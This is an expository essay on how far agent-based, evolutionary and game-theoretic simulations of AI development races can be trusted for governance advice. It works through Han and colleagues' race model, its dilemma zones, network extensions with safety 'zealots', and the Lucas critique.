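# Validity of agent-based simulation models in AI race and governance analysis

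## What race simulations are and what it would mean to trust one

An AI race model is a formal model in which developers, which may represent firms, laboratories or states, compete to reach an AI goal first and can gain speed by neglecting safety. Economists have modelled races for patents since the late 1970s, but in those models research did no harm. In an AI race the competitors can cause a disaster, and researchers usually ask when competition makes one more likely and which rules would restrain the competitors.

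Many of these models run as simulations. An agent-based model is a computer model that specifies how individual actors behave and computes the combined result. Its results depend on what the programmer made the actors do, and there is no record of completed AI races to compare them with. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gave the lack of accessible data as the reason for building a model. Seven years later, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) still described the direct empirical evidence as limited. Researchers nonetheless draw policy advice from race models, so it matters what would justify trusting one.

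### A race between two firms

In a simple AI race, two firms choose in each round between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses these earnings for one round. A safe firm earns 1.0 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one; an unsafe firm earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one. The full game also has a prize for whoever leads at the end, and a risk that the winner then loses everything. A simpler version, used here, drops the prize and gives every unsafe firm a 0.6 probability of losing its earnings for the round. Unsafe development then earns an average of 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96 against a safe rival and 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 against an unsafe one.

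| Average earnings per round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Firm plays unsafe | 0.96 | 0.8 |

Suppose the firms also follow a rule of behaviour: after each round, the one that earned less copies the one that earned more. If one firm starts safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe firm averages 0.96 and the safe firm 0.6, so the safe firm switches. From then on both play unsafe and earn 0.8 each, whereas two safe firms would have earned 1.0 each. This loss results from the earnings and the copying rule together, although nobody programmed it in. The purpose of an agent-based model is to find such consequences. The two-firm case can be worked out by hand, but a case with a hundred firms that make random mistakes and watch only some of their rivals requires a computer.

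A game theorist would drop the copying rule and look in the same table for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The two equilibria are both firms playing unsafe, where a firm that switches alone drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and both playing safe, where it drops from 1.0 to 0.96. The copying firms reach mutual safety only if they start there. The two analyses use the same payoffs and differ only in how they assume firms decide.

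### Four ways to study a race

In a solved game, the researcher writes down the payoffs and derives what the players will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example for AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The parameter *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success.

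Suppose no team knows any capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), provided this is below 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half and five teams on one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

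Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, solve a more elaborate game. Two firms choose their development speed at every moment while a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing, in which the leader pauses to let safety catch up, is the only equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria.

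Derivations of this kind usually require a simple model of the world. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a solved game, lists among its limitations that it has only two symmetric players, while the real race may include private companies and smaller states.

Evolutionary simulations replace players who calculate their best strategy with players who imitate others. They draw on evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members copy the more successful strategies more often. Han and colleagues built the race model that several later papers extend, and the next section examines how it combines proof and computation. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) explains that simulation is used where analytical results are hard to reach, for instance when a network limits who interacts with whom.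 *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds such a network to the original race, in which every participant was equally connected to every other.

In a generative agent-based model, large language models choose the actors' moves, replacing hand-written decision rules. Pham and colleagues simulated races of two to five players this way. They described the state of the race to the language model in a prompt, took its reply as a move, and used a conventional program for the scoring.

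People can also play the developers. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants play a repeated race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In expert role-play, which is less structured, specialists take the parts of laboratories or governments and argue their way through a scenario. Such games can also inform a simulation. Badham (2019) describes a game about a land-use conflict, after which the players explained their motives and the researchers programmed those decision processes into an agent-based model.

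### Passing one check and failing another

Verification means checking that the program does what the model's description says. The two-firm race shows a worse problem than bugs, which is that two programs can both match the description and still give different results. The description said that the firm that earned less copies the firm that earned more, but not how to measure earnings. If the program compares average earnings, a race that starts with one safe and one unsafe firm always ends with both unsafe. If it compares what the firms actually earned that round, after any setback, then in 60 per cent of races the unsafe firm has just lost everything, so it copies its safe rival and both stay safe for good.

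David, Fachada and Rosa (2017) warn in *Verifying and Validating Simulations*, a chapter on social simulation in general, that an apparent mistake in the code is often one of several possible readings of the model. They would call a model verified with reasonable confidence only after someone has successfully replicated it or aligned it with a valid existing model. Replication means rebuilding a published model, preferably with different people and different code, and comparing the results. A second team working only from the written description could well expose an ambiguity that the original team might never notice by rerunning its own program.

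Validation, unlike verification, means checking that the model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose. Pham and colleagues deliberately separated the two, first verifying the program that runs their race and then testing whether the language models could follow it. The models could recall the rules well and still be poor at tracking the state of the race or working out expected payoffs. Verifying the program alone would not have revealed this weakness, and the models' moves would still have looked plausible.

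A result is robust if it still holds when the model's assumptions or parameters change. If the chance of a setback in the two-firm race rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the unsafe firm averages 0.48 against a safe rival's 0.6, so the unsafe firm now copies the safe one and both end up safe. The first result was correct and replicable, but it was not robust to a modest change in one parameter.

Mathematically solved games depend on their assumptions just as much as simulations do. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revisits this result with a game in which the size of a lead affects the probability of winning. It finds that disclosure makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close.

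A result can also be robust within a model whose assumptions don't match how AI is actually developed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all contest or an arms race, and that AI development need not follow either pattern, for example where laboratories share safety benchmarks or agree to spread extraordinary profits. Varying the speeds and risks within a winner-takes-all model would not reveal this mismatch.

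*[In]Credible Models* (2024), a paper on agent-based models in policy-making, defines credibility as a measure of confidence in a model's inferential capability, that is, in how far one can reason from the model to the world. The audience holds this confidence, and it may not match the model's validity. Officials may leave a sound model unused because they do not trust it, but trusting a bad one does more harm. The paper's example is a fishery model that overestimated how fast cod reproduce. Officials believed it, and the result was over-fishing and the near-collapse of the North Atlantic stock.

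### What the model is for

None of these checks has a standard for passing that suits every model. David and colleagues hold that verification and validation only make sense in relation to a simulation's purpose, and race models have quite different purposes.

Prediction is the most demanding purpose, because the modeller has to commit to an outcome before comparing it with what the real system does. For explanation, David and colleagues ask for plausible mechanisms that reproduce behaviour similar to the real system's, and the model may be built after the data are collected. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model after their experiment, and it reproduced the broad pattern of unsafe choices across three levels of risk. The model is therefore a candidate explanation of what their participants did. The match is not evidence that the model would have forecast those choices, since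 the researchers selected its strategies and fitted two of its parameters when they already had the results.

Illustrating a mechanism requires much less. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation showed that mild preferences about neighbours can separate a city into blocks, regardless of any actual city's history. David and colleagues see no separate validation step for models of this sort, because the aim is to propose a mechanism, not to match a particular place. The two-firm race is also an illustration, showing that imitation *can* drive firms away from an outcome both would prefer, but not whether any firm behaves that way.

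Race models appeal to governments because they can be used to compare policies. For this purpose, a model must rank the options correctly under the conditions that actually hold, though it need not forecast a date or a number. Han and colleagues conclude that, in a short race, regulating unsafe development raises welfare only when disaster risk falls within an intermediate band. Below the band, regulation can suppress beneficial innovation, and above it, firms choose safety without regulation. They offer the model as a tool for policy makers, but a policy maker would have to know where the real race lies relative to that band, which the model cannot determine.

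Race models are now being applied to current events. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies one to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the US president and six technology companies signed in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether profit-seeking firms could slow to a safe pace without government intervention, and their answer depends on the size of a disaster risk that nobody has measured.

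### Where the behaviour should come from

Researchers disagree about how much freedom a modeller should have in writing the actors' behaviour. Some argue that modellers must use game theory to derive this behaviour from the actors' payoffs and their expectations of each other or, failing that, base it on another established theory.

In the two-firm race, with the setback risk back at 0.6, a regulator who fines unsafe development 0.3 per round reduces an unsafe firm's average earnings to 0.66 against a safe rival and 0.5 against an unsafe one. A safe firm earns 1.0 and 0.6 against the same rivals, so the fine works on firms that calculate their own best choice, because they earn more by playing safe whatever the rival does. It fails on firms that copy a higher-earning rival. When one such firm is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe firm earns 0.66 to the safe firm's 0.6, so the safe firm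 copies it and both end up with 0.5. A copier looks at what its rival earned, not at what it would earn itself after switching. The fine would have to exceed 0.36 to stop the copying. In a large population the two approaches agree again, since one firm's choice barely alters what the others earn, but there are few leading AI developers. A regulator who relied on the simulation would therefore want a reason to expect developers to copy.

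Papers in the race literature more often adopt this position in practice than argue for it. Fudenberg and Koh accept a pair of strategies as an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by deviating after any possible history of the race. Armstrong and colleagues also derive behaviour from equilibrium, but concede in a footnote that a modeller could use a dynamic process "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium".

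The opposing position treats the simulation as a theory in its own right. On this view, the copying rule is a conjecture about how developers behave and need not be derived from game theory. It has to hold up when other teams rebuild the model, when its assumptions change, and when it is compared with what people do. The fullest support for this view comes from the general literature on simulation, not from work on AI races. David and colleagues treat replication and model comparison as central to the simulation process, and they allow for abstract models that propose a mechanism without deriving it from anything. Han, writing closer to the topic, argues that agent-based models are suited to studying how governance choices affect a competitive race. His own models partly fit both positions, since they take their payoffs from game theory and their behaviour from imitation.

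Both approaches have weaknesses. Derivation often fails to determine the outcome. At intermediate risk, Fudenberg and Koh's firms may race or pace, and something outside the equilibrium conditions has to decide which. Derivation also cannot correct payoffs that describe the wrong contest. A stipulated rule gives an answer, but the modeller could have stipulated another, and a successful replication shows only that the same assumptions lead to the same result. How developers would respond to a new rule is an empirical question, and the human experiment fits neither simple account. In exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and that falling behind in the race also pushed them towards it.

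## The evolutionary race model: what is solved and what is simulated

Han and colleagues released their race model as a preprint in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2020. A reader can derive its main results by hand with a few lines of algebra, and only the later network version needs simulation. In the journal abstract, Han and colleagues add that belief in a race can create one even if none existed before.

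### The rules of the race

Two teams each have to complete *W* development steps. In every round, a safe team pays a safety cost *c* and completes one step. An unsafe team pays nothing and completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. In each round, the teams also split product sales worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, much larger than *b*, and teams that finish together share it.

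Unsafe development carries two risks. In each round, others find out about it with probability *p_fo*, in which case the team sells nothing that round and a safe rival takes the whole market. The team may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability *p_r* if it is always unsafe and half that if it is unsafe half the time. Excluding the prize and the setback, the average earnings for one round are as follows.

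| Earnings in one round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays safe | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *p_fo*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *p_fo* × *b* − *c* |
| Team plays unsafe | (1 − *p_fo*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *p_fo*²)*b*/2 |

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no detection, the four entries are 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0. These are the earnings in the two-firm race of the previous section.

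Han and colleagues allow three strategies for the whole race: Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe. A Conditionally Safe team plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. SS, SU, US and UU denote the four entries above, with the team's own move first. The average earnings per round over a whole race are as follows.

| Average per round | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
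|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | *B*/2*W* + SS | SU | *B*/2*W* + SS |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/*W* + US) | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/2*W* + UU) | (1 − *p_r*)[*sB*/*W* + (*s*/*W*)US + (1 − *s*/*W*)UU] |
| Conditionally Safe | *B*/2*W* + SS | (*s*/*W*)SU + (1 − *s*/*W*)UU | *B*/2*W* + SS |

Two safe teams need *W* rounds and share the prize, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. An unsafe team that beats a safe one collects the whole prize in *W*/*s* rounds, or *sB*/*W* per round. The factor 1 − *p_r* is the unsafe team's chance of avoiding a setback.

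A Conditionally Safe team that meets an Always Unsafe one switches to unsafe play after the first round and matches its speed from then on. But it never catches up, so it gets none of the prize. This is why threatening to retaliate has so little effect in a short race.

### How copying selects a strategy

To get from payoffs to behaviour, Han and colleagues put 100 teams in a population where everyone races everyone else, and let the teams copy each other. A team A with average earnings *f_A* compares itself with a team B with earnings *f_B*, and adopts B's strategy with probability

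1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f_B* − *f_A*))).

The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, a team copies a rival with probability 0.5, regardless of what either earns. At β = 0.1, the value used in the paper's main charts, the probability is 0.73 if the rival earns 10 more and 0.99 if it earns 50 more. The rule leaves out deliberate strategic choice, an objection that the next section discusses. Whether people behave this way has to be tested in experiments, such as the laboratory race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran.

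Occasionally a team also tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume this happens so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. All teams therefore almost always use the same strategy, and a computer can calculate the share of time they spend on each one without simulating random runs. The calculation has to be repeated for every set of parameter values.

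Han and colleagues use risk dominance to get a general result. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one earns more against an opponent equally likely to play either. This criterion follows from the copying rule. At any given mix, the odds that the next switch is towards unsafe development rather than away from it are e^(β × gap), where the gap is how much more the unsafe teams earn on average. For unsafe development to spread from one team to all of them, the population has to pass through every mix from 1 per cent unsafe to 99 per cent. The odds at each mix multiply, so the gaps add up, and over the whole path a team's rivals are on average half safe and half unsafe. The strategy that earns more against this average rival is therefore more likely to take over from the other. This holds for any positive β if the population is large.

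### The dilemma zone

In a short race, the prize outweighs all other earnings. With *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, the prize is worth 50 per round to each of two safe teams, and their market income is 1. The payoff table becomes much simpler if we drop market income and measure earnings in units of *B*/(2*W*).

| Short race, prize only | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1 | 0 |
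| Always Unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *p_r*) | *s*(1 − *p_r*) |

A population of safe teams earns 1 each and a population of unsafe teams earns *s*(1 − *p_r*), so safety is collectively better when *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*. Safety is risk-dominant when the payoffs in its row sum to more than those in the unsafe row, which means 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p_r*), or *p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 arises because, over one race against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival, an unsafe team that avoids a setback wins one and a half prizes in total, while a safe team wins half a prize.

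With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all the teams would earn more if they were all safe, but copying makes them all unsafe. The compliance zone is above 0.78, where copying leads to safety and safety is also better. The innovation zone is below 0.33, where copying leads to unsafe development and the teams earn more that way.

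The algebra is correct and the approximation is good. With the market income restored (*b* = 4, *c* = 1 and a detection probability of one half), the thresholds for Always Safe against Always Unsafe are 0.33 and 0.77. The next table uses these full payoffs at one risk level from each zone.

| Setback risk *p_r* | Each team earns if all are safe | Each team earns if all are unsafe | Safe team against an average rival | Unsafe team against an average rival | Copying leads to |
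|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 68.9 | 26.4 | 102.5 | unsafe |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 45.5 | unsafe |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 26.4 | 11.4 | safe |

Han and colleagues computed the full three-strategy model over a grid of speeds and risks, and the zones matched those derived algebraically. They report the same pattern for values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, although at the low end copying only weakly favours the more successful strategy. At a risk of 0.6 and β = 0.001, a lone unsafe team is about seven times as likely to take over a safe population as a lone safe team is to take over an unsafe one. At the same risk and β = 0.1, a lone safe team almost never takes over an unsafe population.

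Looking for Nash equilibria in the same payoff table gives a different boundary. Against a safe rival, unsafe development has the higher payoff only while the risk *p_r* is below 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 0.67 for *s* = 1.5. Below that threshold, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it there are two equilibria, one with both teams safe and one with both unsafe, and the unsafe one persists until the risk reaches about 0.98. The lower edge of the dilemma zone thus follows from the payoffs alone, while the upper edge also depends on the copying rule. At a risk of 0.8, copying leads to safety, but two payoff-maximizing firms that each expected the other to be unsafe would both stay unsafe.

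### Why regulating every race can reduce welfare

The table of three risks shows why Han and colleagues would regulate a short race only in the dilemma zone. Suppose a regulator could make every team develop safely. At a risk of 0.6, this would raise each team's earnings from 30.6 to 51. At 0.9 it would change nothing, because the teams are already safe. At 0.1 it would cut earnings from 68.9 to 51, a loss of about a quarter, and the loss would be over 60 per cent if unsafe development were three times as fast as safe development.

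This follows from the payoffs, but the model measures welfare as developers' average earnings and leaves out users and bystanders. In the model, a setback wipes out the developer's earnings but does not harm the public. The conclusion that regulation in the innovation zone destroys welfare is therefore only about the industry's income. Any harm to outsiders would lower the level of risk at which safety becomes the better outcome, but the model does not estimate that harm.

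Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also hurts the other team, and they report that the short-race boundaries did not move. The lower boundary depends on how an all-safe population compares with an all-unsafe one, and this version cannot change that comparison. A safe team loses a share of its earnings when an unsafe rival has a setback, but the payoff between two unsafe teams is unchanged. If two unsafe teams ran independent risks and either setback ruined both, each would keep its earnings with probability (1 − *p_r*)². Safety would then become collectively better at a risk of about 0.18 instead of 0.33, and much of the innovation zone would disappear.

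Detection, the only form of regulation in the model, has almost no effect in a short race. A team caught in misconduct loses its market income for that round but can still win the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which the team loses that income for many later rounds too, but the short-race result was the same because the team could still win the prize. They acknowledge that in a real race, detected misconduct might delay a team's progress toward the prize, and they leave this for later work. In effect, their short-race advice compares no regulation with perfect, costless regulation.

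Later models from the same group include actual penalties. In his 2022 overview, Han reports that punishing all unsafe development reduces it in the dilemma zone but also suppresses it in the innovation zone, where the model counts it as beneficial. Penalties that apply only where there is a voluntary safety commitment also reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but without this side effect. Both results use the original definition of welfare, so they again measure over-regulation as lost income for developers.

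### Longer races and larger groups

If the same prize is a million steps away, it adds only about 0.01 to a team's earnings per round, and market income decides the outcome. Two safe teams now earn *b*/2 − *c* each, and two unsafe teams earn (1 − *p_r*)(1 − *p_fo*²)*b*/2. Speed does not affect this comparison.

In long races, copying tends to favour the safe strategies, sometimes even when the teams would earn more if all were unsafe. With a detection probability of one half and a setback risk of 0.2, each team earns 1.2 if everyone is unsafe and 1.0 if everyone is safe. Yet safety is risk-dominant, because an unsafe team loses the whole market to a safe rival if it is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this long-race dilemma zone should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

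This advice depends heavily on the cost of safety. Without detection, safety is collectively better in a long race when *p_r* exceeds 2*c*/*b*. Han and colleagues set *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, so safety costs half of what a safe team earns from the market, and the threshold is 0.5. If safety cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.05, and risk-taking would be worth encouraging only when *p_r* was below that. A policy maker would need to know what share of revenue teams spend on safety before acting on this result.

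The preprint's payoff table also appears to be inconsistent with its stated rule. A Conditionally Safe team that races an Always Unsafe one plays unsafe in every round but the first, so under the rule it should face nearly the full risk of a setback, but its entry in the table leaves that risk out. The omission matters little in a short race, where the entry is tiny compared with the prize. In a long race without detection, it makes Conditionally Safe risk-dominant against Always Unsafe once the risk reaches 0.25, whereas the stated rule would put the threshold at 0.5. Safety also becomes collectively better at 0.5, so the correction removes the long-race dilemma when there is no detection. Han and colleagues' version with fully shared setbacks includes the missing factor, and they find that the two thresholds coincide in that version.

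With more than two teams in a short race, the dilemma zone grows. Its lower edge stays at 1 − 1/*s*, but its upper edge moves to 1 − 1/(*N* × *H_N* × *s*), where *N* is the number of teams and *H_N* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For two teams, *N* × *H_N* is 3, as before. For five teams it is about 11.4, and with *s* = 1.5 the upper edge rises from 0.78 to 0.94. As *N* grows, the edge approaches 1 and the compliance zone nearly disappears, because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams calculate their choices instead of copying each other, also found that danger increases with the number of competitors. This agreement between two different accounts of behaviour is some reason to believe the result, although both give the winner everything.

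The size of the dilemma zone depends considerably on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes AI development as often closer to winner-takes-most. If a safe team that loses to an unsafe one in a two-team short race still gets a fifth of the prize when the race ends, then with *s* = 1.5 safety becomes risk-dominant at a risk of about 0.59 instead of 0.78. The zone's lower edge does not move, because identical teams still split the prize evenly, so the zone narrows by more than 40 per cent.

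Long races with many teams are also affected by the assumption that the market *b* stays the same size however many teams share it, while every safe team pays the full cost *c*. Safety can therefore be collectively better only if *b* is greater than *N* × *c*. Han and colleagues raised *b* from 4 to 6 for their five-team charts. At *b* = 4, five safe teams would each earn 0.8 from the market and spend 1.0 on safety, so they would be better off unsafe even if a setback were certain.

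### Races on a network

All of this assumes that every team races every other team. Teams with the same strategy are interchangeable, so a population of 100 teams with two strategies has only 101 possible states, one for each number of unsafe teams. If teams compete only with their neighbours on a network, it also matters which teams are unsafe. A network of 1,000 teams has 2^1000 possible states, and the formula for risk dominance no longer applies. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022), which Theodor Cimpeanu wrote with the four researchers who developed the original model, therefore uses simulation.

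They kept the payoffs but dropped the Conditionally Safe strategy. Each developer starts as Always Safe or Always Unsafe at random, races each of its neighbours separately and adds up the earnings. A randomly chosen developer then compares itself with a random neighbour and copies it according to the rule above, with β = 1. The team ran this on four main kinds of network:

- a complete network of 100 developers, in which everyone is connected to everyone else, as in the original model;
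- a square grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each, plus a variant with eight;
- Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 developers, which grow by attaching newcomers preferentially to well-connected members, so that a few hubs have very many links;
- Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin networks of the same size, which also have hubs but contain many more triangles, meaning that a developer's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

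Developers in both kinds of hub network had four links on average. For these networks, each data point averages 25 runs on each of 10 separately generated networks. Every run lasted 10,000 generations, and the team measured the share of unsafe developers over the last 1,000 steps.

On the complete network, the simulations agreed with the boundaries that Han and colleagues had derived. This is a useful check of the program against a proof, though the same people wrote both. The check does not cover the article's text, which prints both long-race conditions with the inequality sign reversed. The accompanying sentence makes the intended meaning clear, but another team that coded the conditions as printed would put safety on the wrong side of each boundary.

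The grids gave almost the same results as the complete network, so having fewer neighbours makes little difference by itself. On networks with hubs, safe development in short races survived across a much wider part of the dilemma zone, especially at its riskier end and on the networks with many triangles. The hubs did not help near the low-risk end. In long races, these networks had more unsafe development where it raised the developers' earnings, but also some where it lowered them.

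The payoffs suggest why hubs matter. In a short race with *s* = 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.6, an unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns 40 × 60.5, or about 2,420. Its high earnings lead its neighbours to copy it, and once they are all unsafe the hub earns only 40 × 30.6, or about 1,220. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 40 × 51, or 2,040. Copying therefore undermines an unsafe hub's success but reinforces a safe hub's. In the supplement, Cimpeanu and colleagues removed the hubs' advantage in total income by dividing each developer's earnings by its number of links, and the networks then behaved almost like the grids.

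So the result depends on hubs being richer because they take part in more races, each with its own full prize. That assumption is reasonable for a company that sells AI products in 40 separate markets, but much less so for a race to a single breakthrough, where there is one prize however many rivals a company has.

### Influencing a minority

Cimpeanu and colleagues then asked whether a regulator could exploit the hubs. They converted developers into "safety zealots", who always stay safe, starting with the best-connected developer and working down through the top tenth. In a short race with a setback risk of 0.5, converting the hubs sharply increased safety among the rest, but the gains soon levelled off as more developers were converted. At a risk of 0.1, where the developers earn more by being unsafe, the same conversions reduced unsafe development only gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues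 see this as an advantage for a regulator who does not know the true risk, since targeting a few hubs does a lot of good at the higher risk and little damage at the lower one.

In long races the effect was far stronger. A single zealot in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was enough to make nearly everyone act safely in most runs. This happened both at a risk of 0.3, where safety was the better outcome, and at 0.1, where it was not. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a much more serious problem for a regulator in long races, at least if welfare means the developers' earnings.

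Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that governance could concentrate on a minority of well-connected participants and let their influence spread, which they say can ease the tensions of the race in nearly all cases. In their supplement, however, the effect was too weak to remove the problem when only a tenth of the hubs were zealots, and speeding those zealots up or giving them enormous extra funding helped only very slightly. In populations where everyone races everyone else, making 10 per cent of all developers zealots had very little effect on the others.

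These findings were computed for particular settings, and no proof extends them to others. The setting β = 1, which Cimpeanu and colleagues justify by citing laboratory experiments, deserves more scrutiny. Because β multiplies a difference in earnings, its meaning depends on the units, and a value measured with small laboratory stakes does not carry over to a prize of 10,000. With earnings in the hundreds or thousands, β = 1 means that a developer practically always copies a richer neighbour and almost never a poorer one. The supplement suggests that zealots might matter in fully connected populations if β were much lower.

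The network is an even larger assumption. A link in the simulation means that two developers compete and that each may copy the other. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite research on collaboration between firms and co-authorship between scientists as evidence that real networks are unequal enough to have hubs. But firms that collaborate need not be rivals, and a laboratory may well copy a competitor with which it has no ties. If the leading developers all watch and compete with each other, they form a complete network, where zealots had very little influence in the simulation.

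## Does a race simulation need game theory beneath it?

In Cimpeanu and colleagues' network simulation, developers copy neighbours that earn more, so a few well-connected "zealots" who always stay safe can lead others to do the same. Real developers would also know that the zealots will never cut corners, and could profit from it. At a setback risk of 0.6 in a short race, a developer facing a rival that is certain to stay safe earns an average of 60.5 per round by being unsafe and 51 by being safe, so using zealots to spread safety works only as long as no developer does this calculation.

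The economist Robert Lucas made the general version of this argument in 1976 about the equations governments used to forecast the economy. The equations described how people had behaved under earlier policies. People change their behaviour when policy changes, so the equations could fail when a government used them to predict the effects of a new policy. The usual remedy is to model what people want and know and derive their response from that, which for a race model means giving it a game-theoretic foundation.

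### Deriving the response to a policy

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show how such a derivation can be useful in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They added a Windfall Clause to the version of Armstrong and colleagues' game in which every team knows every team's capability. Under the clause, developers pledge to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI.

Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its chance of a safe win is then about *s* − Δ, and since a safe win is worth 1, this is also its expected value. If it stays behind, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety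 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the firms pledge half the prize and value the donated half as much as the winner values its profits, the effective enmity halves, the leader's safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If they instead regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster falls only to 52 per cent. A simulation that fixed the leader's safety at 0.3, because developers behaved that way before the pledge, would show no effect.

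The derivation also shows that the policy works only by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. The clause lowers the value of the prize for winners and losers alike, but that change cancels out of the firms' decision. Someone who doubts the result therefore knows to dispute how much the firms would value the donations.

Under Han and colleagues' copying rule, teams' behaviour responds to policy, so it is not fixed in Lucas's sense. If a regulator cuts the prize, unsafe teams earn less and fewer teams copy them. But copiers do not look ahead. If a government announces that it will bar unsafe systems from the market next year, a calculating firm may rush to finish before the deadline, while a copier carries on until somebody's earnings change.

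### Selection in place of choice

This lack of foresight underlies the common objection that evolutionary models replace strategic choice with selection. The objection is made more directly in the general literature than in work on AI races. In *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (1998), the economist George Mailath described the players in evolutionary models as naive because they don't see that their own behaviour may change what their opponents do later, and they ignore that their opponents are adjusting too. He still thought the approach useful. Bova and colleagues also distinguish between rational agents and firms that learn from each other, but they cite Han's work as evidence that the safety problem is not limited to rational agents.

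The naivety matters more when there are few competitors. A laboratory considering a pause will ask how its main rival would respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. Firms that only imitate would never work out such a strategy themselves, and could adopt it only if the modeller had included it among the strategies to copy.

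Defenders of evolutionary models can reply that selection often leads to the same outcome as deliberate choice. They can cite what the mathematicians Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. It applies to the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of a very large population grows faster the more its earnings exceed the average. Every stable resting point of this equation is a Nash equilibrium. At any other resting point, a few members who tried a better strategy would earn more than the rest, others would copy them, and the population would move away.

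The short race in Han and colleagues' model fits this reply, even though its population is only 100. Whatever the level of risk, copying between Always Safe and Always Unsafe never settles on an outcome that a payoff-maximizing firm would want to leave.

But the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the population will reach when there are several. In the short race with *s* = 1.5, safe and unsafe development are both equilibria at risks between 0.67 and 0.98, and the copying rule determines which one the population reaches. A policy maker who uses the model to predict whether firms will be safe in this range is therefore relying on the copying rule, without support from the link to Nash equilibrium.

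Some populations also never settle. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to another, imitation can keep the population cycling among strategies indefinitely. A race with only a safe and an unsafe strategy can't cycle under the replicator equation, but one with conditional strategies and penalties might.

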